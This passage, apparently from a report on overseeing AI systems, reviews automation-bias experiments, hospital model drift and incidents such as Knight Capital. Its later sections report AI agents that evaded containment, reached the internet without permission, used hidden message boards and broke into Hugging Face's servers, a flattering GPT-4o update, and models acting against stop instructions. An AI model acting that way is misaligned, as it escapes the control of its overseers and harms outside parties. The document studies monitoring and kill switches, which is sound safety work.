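False alarms may do more damage than badly timed warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes two laboratory experiments on spotting road hazards. In the first, an early warning sped up detection by about 0.4 seconds even though only 80 per cent of warnings were reliable. In the second, where the errors included false alarms, warnings did not help at any level of reliability. The second experiment also changed how often hazards appeared, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

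### Remedies

#### Planted errors

Planted errors are a good way to measure supervision, but there is less evidence that they improve it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which scientific reviewers examined papers with known errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training packages helped only modestly. Peer review differs from checking insurance claims, but given these results, the insurer's figure of 90 per cent for errors caught looks optimistic unless its own tests confirm it. With 500,000 claims a year and p at 1 per cent, handlers who caught only 30 per cent of errors would let through 3,500 wrongful refusals a year instead of 500.

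*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws to test the whole chain of AI monitors and human reviewers. If the insurer used software to choose which refusals handlers see, it would need to plant errors before that software ran. Otherwise the test would measure how well handlers catch the errors they see, but miss the errors that never reach them.

#### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

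*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* argues that people should form their own judgment and at least one alternative before they see an AI recommendation, because seeing it early may crowd out other possibilities. The argument is theoretical, though it makes testable predictions. The low rates of automation bias in the West Point comparison are consistent with it, but all participants answered before seeing the recommendation, so the figures cannot show how much the order contributed.

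The remedy is also expensive, because independent verdicts on all 500 refusals would cost about €5,000 a week, as much as having handlers decide those claims without the model. The organisation could instead hide the model's recommendation for a random tenth of the claims, at about €500 a week, and compare those decisions with the rest.

#### Explanations and warnings

Explanations often fail to help people supervise AI. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that people rely too much on recommendations with simple explanations because they engage with them only superficially. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn over several rounds to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic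 AI still influenced decisions even though the screen showed how much gender and nationality counted towards each applicant's grade.

The content of an explanation may matter. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made participants' parole decisions fairer. This does not show that explanations help people find all kinds of errors.

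The evidence for warnings about particular cases is stronger. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, who could consult ChatGPT on six cases. ChatGPT's suggestions contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the AI's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

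The benefit could be smaller in practice. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. But models trained on similar data share errors, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that was worth only about two independent votes. A traffic light would show green when the models make the same mistake.

#### Time and accountability

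The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong labels when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. But Vinas and colleagues found that physicians' attitudes to AI had no significant effect. The insurer can act on the finding about effort by making it as easy to overrule a refusal as to confirm one. At present, handlers may have to write a justification to overrule a refusal, but can confirm one with a click.

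There is less evidence on time limits. The trial in Pakistan gave both groups 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, so it cannot show how a handler with 40 seconds per claim would perform. More time removes one obstacle to careful checking, but people may still not check carefully.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. It matters whom people feel accountable to. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. If the insurer tells handlers that they are responsible for each decision but rewards them for refusing claims, they may refuse more claims without deciding more carefully.

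### Who should own a stop decision

AI agents now supervise other agents, which raises the same issue of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

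With three of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 35 to 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With the other two, the difference was at most about five points. The table shows how several changes affected the share of cases caught, averaged over the five models. The last column shows how much of each gain Srinivasan and colleagues could attribute to agents testing the finished program, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

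| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team whose manager publishes a safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 | 62% |

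Agents in ordinary teams tested the whole program less often. When they did notice harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The safety lead had the authority to change any part of the program and the duty to check that the whole was safe. The specification seems instead to have made agents more cautious in their own parts. Having both a lead and a specification was the most reliable remedy.

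Two less successful arrangements are particularly relevant to escalation. In one, every programmer was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In the other, any programmer who noticed a safety concern had to report it to the manager, who decided what to do. Neither reliably closed the gap, and a rule that people must report problems achieves little if nobody is looking for them.

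For the insurer, this supports giving the stop criterion one named owner who must check what reaches customers and has the power to halt the model. The support is indirect because the agents were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, were writing software, and never had to stop a running system. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained it less clearly. A single owner can also be absent or mistaken, so the insurer still needs its escalation ladder and default stop.

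Experiments provide much less evidence on halting a system than on correcting it. Most let people reject one recommendation at a time, which takes little effort and affects one case. A manager who halts a claims model disrupts the whole department and may have to justify a false alarm. Some AI models have also acted against stop instructions in tests, so a supervisor needs a technical control that enforces the decision to stop.

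### Laboratory tasks and professional work

Critics can object that these tasks are too artificial to reveal much about real supervision, since students who answer alarms for an hour have little in common with a chief risk officer. The studies with professionals partly answer this objection. Physicians, radiologists, bankers and recruiters were all influenced by bad advice in tasks related to their work, and Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in physicians that they had earlier found in the general public.

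But the tasks were simplified. The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* treated an invented disease and had no patient histories, colleagues or medical literature to consult. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable, since participants had no reason to distrust them. The participants' ratings of the drug are harder to excuse, because they had seen the recoveries themselves.

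Errors were also more frequent in the experiments than they are at the insurer. The AI advice was wrong in half of the cases in the two ChatGPT trials and for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. At the insurer, 3 in 100 recommendations to refuse are normally wrong, so a handler sees about 32 correct ones for every error. Ten correct suggestions were enough to establish trust among the radiologists. Real handlers could therefore be less alert than the participants in the experiments, even though they know their work better and have the full file.

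A competent person can also miss most of the errors in real work that matters to them. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) analyses three scientific experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors introduced by the specialised agents under the lead agent. Other agents caught some of the rest, so these figures do not measure the safety of the whole team.

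The insurer can get evidence that better matches its own conditions by running an experiment on its handlers. It could randomly assign half of the planted errors to a screen that hides the model's recommendation until the handler has written a verdict. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 70 to 85 per cent of errors caught, it would need about 120 planted errors on each screen. Planting 20 a week, it would take 12 weeks to reach the total of 240. It would need more if a few handlers account for most of the missed errors.

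Because a randomised trial assigns supervisors by chance, it can show whether a screen, a warning or a second check changes what they catch. Whether an insurer will keep paying for a slower screen once the backlog grows, or its head of claims will halt the model in the week after a storm, depends on budgets, targets and relations between departments. The trial holds these constant, so it cannot establish what either would decide.

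## Field studies: what monitoring of systems in use has found

Field studies follow AI systems through months or years of ordinary work, including the staff shortages and software changes that experiments exclude. Hospitals have published the most complete studies. They can check their models more easily than the insurer can because they usually learn what happened to a patient.

### How much hospital models decline

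Nobody has a good estimate of how often deployed models get worse. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites an analysis from several fields in which performance declined over time in 91 per cent of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will decline. Some models hold fairly steady. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) stayed near 0.70 for 19 weeks after launch, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

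*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during that time. The table gives each measure before launch, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

| What the model predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope | Wait for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
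| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies. A calibration slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme; the model tends to overstate high risks and understate low ones. In the intensive-care and sepsis models, calibration worsened clearly within six months, while AUROC fell by only 0.01. The models still ranked patients almost as well, but a given score no longer corresponded to the same risk, so a fixed alert threshold could flag too many or too few patients.

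The claims model could fail in the same way. Suppose it recommends refusing claims that it rates, on average, as 97 per cent likely to be invalid. If only 94 per cent are invalid, 6 in 100 refusals are wrong, twice the predicted 3, even if the model still ranks claims well.

Calibration worsened first in some systems, but the scan model's AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, when its calibration slope was still statistically compatible with 1. The insurer should therefore track both AUROC and calibration.

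Some of the early decline may have come from moving from stored test data to live data rather than from later drift. *High Time for Pathology AI* and Kopanitsa both deal with models that stay fixed between updates, and Kopanitsa excluded systems that developers often retrained. A model that learns every night could decline or recover faster.

### Which signs came first

Kopanitsa also measured the share of expected inputs that were missing when a model made its prediction, and how late the data arrived. Both changed before or as calibration worsened. In the intensive-care and sepsis models, the gaps grew mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory tests and unfinished notes. These operational measures explained an extra 21 to 28 per cent of the variation in calibration, depending on which model Kopanitsa left out of the calculation. Changes in the patient population explained 5 to 7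 per cent. All these measures drifted gradually over the same months, so the gaps did not necessarily cause the decline.

Missing inputs are still a useful indicator because a computer can count them the same day. If the insurer counted the claims that reach the model without photographs or a repair estimate, it would notice a broken upload page within hours, long before the first appeals succeed.

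Changes in the inputs can also be harmless, as the theory of drift predicts. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, monitors a model that selects chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. In mid-2023, according to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), the monitor detected a shift in the recorded results of a blood test for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. The model gave this test little weight, so the shift posed little danger to its predictions and was not a reason to stop the model.

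Such changes are common. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, replayed 455,496 emergency visits to an Australian hospital over six years and found substantial drift. The insurer can keep the number of alarms manageable by setting tighter limits on the inputs that most affect a refusal and only logging changes in the others.

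### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a hospital switching off an AI alert involves a model that did not change. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a regression formula with fixed coefficients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. It calculated a score for each patient every 15 minutes.

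#### The alerts that Michigan switched off

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis model's alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later compared the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems in a week shortly before the first COVID-19 case and a week shortly after it. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent, but alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

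Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct, though some accounts of the episode call them spurious. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed attention. Even correct alerts can burden nurses who have no time to act on them, and staff had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, not COVID-19.

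A control chart could probably have signalled the problem about a week before Michigan acted. In the third week, 15 per cent of patients across the 24 hospitals had an alert. At a hospital of average size, with about 286 patients, the usual limit of three standard deviations above the normal 9 per cent would be about 14 per cent. The pattern varied between hospitals, so this calculation cannot show exactly when Michigan's own chart would have done so. The total number of alerts would have been a poor indicator because the hospitals had fewer patients, and in the second week the total was still below its pre-pandemic level. For the same reason, the insurer should watch the share of claims refused as well as the number.

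#### What the validation found

The model had performed poorly before the pandemic too. Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and published the results in 2021. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67 per cent) despite raising alerts in 6,971 stays. Its AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, staff would have to examine eight patients with an alert to find one with sepsis.

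Doctors had already recognised many of those cases. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how each defined a correct prediction. Epic had identified cases from billing records and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. A model can look accurate under Epic's definition by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) supports this concern, reporting that the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients received tests or treatment.

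The insurer would make the same mistake if it counted a refusal as correct whenever a handler confirmed it, instead of relying on the blind re-examination.

The case also shows that statistical drift alarms can miss a model that has been poor since launch, because they compare the model with its own past. Catching the problem would have required both a limit based on acceptable harm and a local test of the model against true outcomes.

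#### The second version

Results for the first version varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROC values from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version of a sepsis prediction model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The hospitals used the new version for alerts and ran the old one silently, so the researchers could compare them on the same patients. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100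 organisations still used the old one.

However, hospitals cannot safely copy each other's settings. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare one of 37. At those thresholds, hospitals would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that occurred within the next 12 hours, so only 3 to 5 per cent of the alerts were true by that measure. In the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, most students answered alerts only as often as they were true. Nurses who did the same would ignore at least 95 per cent of these alerts.

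It is also uncertain which patients actually had sepsis. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture, given antibiotics and recorded signs of organ failure, so they could not count patients whose sepsis nobody treated. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that then make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

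### How hospitals respond to drift

Many American hospitals do not check their machine learning models after launch. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 58.1 per cent of hospitals with such models evaluated or monitored them after launch in 2024. The share that checked accuracy for all or most models rose from 62.6 per cent in 2023 to 70.7 per cent in 2024, and the share that checked for bias rose from 45 to 56.9 per cent. The hospitals reported their own practices, and a single check after launch may count as monitoring.

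Large hospitals were 15 percentage points more likely than small ones to use machine learning, and belonging to a health system added 27 points. Published studies come mostly from large organisations with their own researchers, such as the four health systems that tested the second version of Epic's model. A small hospital that buys the same model may have nobody to test it.

Staff may also disagree about whose job monitoring is. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, describes how new treatment guidelines or different laboratory equipment can make a model fail. People who do not run the model usually make those changes. At the insurer, the staff who rewrite policy terms should therefore have to notify the owner of the claims model before a change takes effect.

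Retraining can reduce prediction error. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated different retraining schedules using records of past visits to a children's emergency department. The average gap between predicted and actual admission rates was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 without retraining. Because this was a simulation, it did not include the risk that a weekly update could be faulty when released.

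*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause before retraining, which seems right. If the insurer's upload page loses photographs, retraining may adapt the claims model to their absence when it would be better to repair the page. Retraining can also leave some people worse off. *Emerging algorithmic bias* notes that hospitals usually maintain one common model for the whole patient population, so good average performance could hide a decline for one group.

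### How people supervise coding agents

Evidence on AI agents in daily use comes largely from their suppliers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it work without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (continuous stretches of work), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

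Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent actively instead of approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that they do not intervene much more often. The rates do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments, so they cannot establish which interpretation is right. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

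People examine some requests much more closely than others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests for single actions but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans. Most single actions are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. But in an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands. The share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

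This gives the insurer a reason to ask handlers for fewer, larger decisions. A handler might review an agent's plan for investigating a claim and its final recommendation, without approving every file it opens. However, plans are more a matter of taste than file access is, so users who rejected 39 per cent of plans did not necessarily find errors in all of them.

Many users had also weakened or removed the approval step. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In June 2026, about 48 per cent of active users of the command-line version had set rules that let the agent run practically any command. A company that relies on approval as a safeguard therefore needs to measure how often it is switched on, and this rate is a simple, inexpensive KCI.

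Since August 2026, Anthropic has been replacing routine approvals with an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as risky. In a review of sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system, 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent with the automated check. Users chose their mode, and another model graded the harm, so the check may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic also used these figures to justify a change to its own product.

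#### How much agents act for themselves

Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About 80 per cent came from agents with some apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. Some 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A model classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true share involving a person is probably below 73 per cent.

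If an agent at the insurer took 20 actions for each of 5,000 claims a week, even 0.8 per cent would come to 800 irreversible actions a week. The insurer would do better to count these separately than to rely on an average across all actions.

Human involvement also fell with task complexity, from 87 per cent of actions in the simplest tasks to 67 per cent in the most complex. Long tasks have too many steps for a person to approve each one. The agent partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But questions are an unreliable safeguard in a system that keeps learning. Cursor's model learned to ask them to avoid risky edits.

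Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result before they use it. It is harder to test whether a refusal is wrong, so the insurer should not assume that its handlers can move as quickly from approving actions to intervening occasionally.

### What monitoring costs

The clearest drawback in the hospital studies is the staff time that alerts take. If a nurse needs five minutes for each alert, the second Epic model requires about two to three hours of work for every case it catches within 12 hours. Suppressing repeated alerts for eight hours reduces this workload considerably, but most of the remaining alerts are still false.

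Determining the true outcomes can take even more work. Wong and colleagues labelled all 227,091 visits automatically, although physician review is the accepted standard. At ten minutes a file, physicians would have needed almost 38,000 hours. A random sample of 400 files would take 67 hours but contain only about 13 sepsis cases, too few to measure reliably how many the model misses. Hospitals can reduce this problem by sampling more heavily from patients with high scores and weighting the results, much as the insurer can recheck more of its large claims.

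Automated checks cost less. Anthropic reports that its check adds a small amount of computing to each action, and the company no longer charges most Claude Code subscribers for it. Anthropic cannot reliably link the separate requests that a customer's agent makes, so it sees single actions but not the whole task. The insurer can avoid this problem in its own logs by attaching the claim number to every action from the start.

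The benefits are much harder to measure, because harm that monitoring prevents leaves no record. When Michigan paused its alerts, nurses got relief, but nobody could observe which patients would have been treated earlier with the alerts on. The insurer could get better evidence by first introducing its daily checks in a randomly chosen half of its branches and comparing the wrongful refusals that blind rechecks find in each half. It should do this before the checks become standard, while it still has branches without them.

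## Case reports: systems stopped in time, late or not at all

A case report reconstructs what the first sign of a single incident was, who saw it, who could stop the system and how long stopping it took. One report can prove that a safeguard can fail in a particular way, but it cannot prove that a different safeguard would have worked, because nobody can repeat the incident with that safeguard in place.

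Case reports also cannot establish how common a failure is, even when outsiders count the incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. Bonta says the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even if a court accepts that number, calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times OpenAI's agents ran without trouble.

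### Knight Capital, 2012: a trading system without a stop criterion

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges ran out of control for 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The software was not AI and did not learn, but an incomplete update had changed its behaviour. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated and set out its findings in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

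The software, called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them out. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function.

In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that used to turn on the old function. When orders arrived with that switch on, the eighth server ran the old function, which could no longer detect that an order was complete.

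| Time on 1 August 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:01 | An internal system begins to email staff about an error in SMARS |
| 09:30 | The market opens after 97 such emails. SMARS sends unwanted orders, and senior staff see large positions building up |
| 09:30 to about 10:15 | Technicians look for the fault while SMARS keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven sound servers, which then run the old function too |
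| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders, after 4 million trades in 154 stocks |

Knight therefore had an hour and a half of warning before the market opened. The emails named both SMARS and the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and the staff who received them generally did not review them. The SEC concludes that a procedure for monitoring these messages could have prevented the losses. This is plausible, but the order gives no figure for how many such emails arrived on a normal day, and if there were dozens, 97 might not have stood out.

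Knight also had a $2 million limit on positions in the account that collected the unexplained trades, but it had not connected this limit to anything that could block orders. The screen staff used to monitor positions did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

In 45 minutes, Knight built up about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. At that average pace of almost $2.5 million a second, the account would have passed its limit in about one second.

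Knight's staff had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They looked for the cause first, and one of their attempted repairs made the problem worse. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that speed, automatic stops are clearly better than manual ones, judging by the earlier comparison of the two. Knight already used automatic stops in one of its trading groups, where certain strategies shut down when they exceeded limits on profit and loss.

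Ten months earlier, Knight had missed a chance to find the gap. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly generated prices from test data, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not examine whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised Knight for making only changes that would prevent the exact same problem from recurring.

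Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software procedures, the link between its limits and its orders, and its response to incidents. The insurer's written instructions should require staff to halt the claims model before looking for the cause, the reverse of the order Knight's staff followed.

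### GPT-4o, 2025: testers' doubts against good scores

People warned about the flattering update to GPT-4o, but the numbers were reassuring. OpenAI says it released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault could reach many people in three days. Nobody can add up the damage as the SEC did for Knight, because it consists of things like encouragement to act on impulse.

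According to the Marketing AI Institute, OpenAI then pledged to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch, improve its pre-release tests, and give more weight to long-term and qualitative feedback. It also promised to change its training methods and the model's standing instructions.

A rule that a fault blocks a launch is a stop criterion applied before release. But a rule about sycophancy covers only the fault OpenAI had just found, and the next update may go wrong in a way that no test measures. The pledge on qualitative feedback is broader because testers can object to anything, but it is hard to enforce unless the company also decides how many objections are enough.

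The insurer could set such a number. Suppose five experienced handlers try each update to the claims model, and the release waits if at least two object. If each handler mistakenly objects to one sound update in ten, the rule delays 8 per cent of sound updates. If each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a fault, the rule stops 81 per cent of faulty updates. If one objection were enough to delay a release, the rule would stop 97 per cent of faulty updates but also delay 41 per cent of sound ones. These figures assume that the handlers judge independently, so they should write down their verdicts before they talk to each other or see the test scores.

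### OpenAI's research agents, 2026: eight weeks from first sign to stop

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had intended them to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and CyberScoop also mention a June alert described in OpenAI's longer technical report. The software developer Willison describes the contacts between OpenAI and Hugging Face in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

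| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 7–8 July | Evaluations resume. Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
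| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. OpenAI contacts it, unaware that its own agents are responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation runs |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and discloses its involvement |

OpenAI began the final stop 22 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after its staff's first observation. Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. The agents obtained some private data and credentials, but OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

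Poor escalation explains part of the delay. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. They had the damaged service repaired, which happened to erase the board, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI had fixed the service but had not dealt with the agents' behaviour, much as Knight had dealt only with its test data in 2011. Before the restart, OpenAI could have tested whether agents could still reach the internet. This might have kept the evaluations on hold, though the test could have missed a route OpenAI did not yet know about.

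OpenAI's monitors for reading a model's written reasoning were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so the incident is not an independent test of it. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and they let the evaluation run after receiving one on 27 June.

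OpenAI therefore changed both its monitors and its rules for responding to alerts. It paused part of its training for two weeks and set out more clearly who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the 30-minute pause rule mentioned earlier then applies, bringing the total to about an hour, compared with 22 days in the summer.

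The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the model activity it covers. If the insurer paid a supplier €10,000 a week to run the claims model, similar monitoring would cost another €2,000 a week. One wrongful refusal costs about €2,760 on the earlier figures, so the monitoring would pay for itself if it prevented three such refusals every four weeks.

Outsiders can learn of an incident much later than the developer does. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions in June on an Australian government website for health statistics, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. A company that uses someone else's agents should therefore include an incident-reporting deadline in the contract.

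### 20 September 2026: an automatic stop that failed

OpenAI's new monitoring soon detected a real incident. On 20 September, a research model in training had to find obscure information without using the internet. It got around the restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, TechSpot reports. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

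The failed stop also seems to have delayed the staff's response. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff who expect software to halt anything dangerous may assume that a run is safe because it continues. If the alert belonged to the most serious class, the 30-minute rule from August required a pause about two hours before the actual one.

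The same thing could happen on the insurer's escalation ladder, where at 15:30 software withdraws the model's ability to recommend refusals. The head of claims should receive confirmation at 15:31. If none arrives, they should assume that the stop has failed and withdraw the ability by hand.

The direct harm was small. The model sent the chatbot one test question and 18 requests for help, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI nevertheless paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools. It did so because of a flaw in its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. This safety case depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring detecting any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the model was able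 to reach the internet.

A broken assumption is a good reason for a halt because it can reveal a danger before much harm occurs. The insurer assumes that a handler decides every refusal before the letter goes out. If a single letter goes out without a handler's decision, the insurer should stop mailing refusals, even if that refusal was correct.

OpenAI also said that before restarting, it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and have testers attack the system again. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. The model involved did not return to training, and OpenAI planned to train a replacement from a fresh start. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the lasting changes. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires safety cases during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published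 during the pause, OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet make safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

### A halt within 35 seconds

On 9 November, OpenAI announced a central stop for its research systems. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the steps:

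1. Each research job receives its own identification number, and a job that involves agents must also have an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
3. To stop the job, a monitoring system or a person tells Control Room to cancel its permission.
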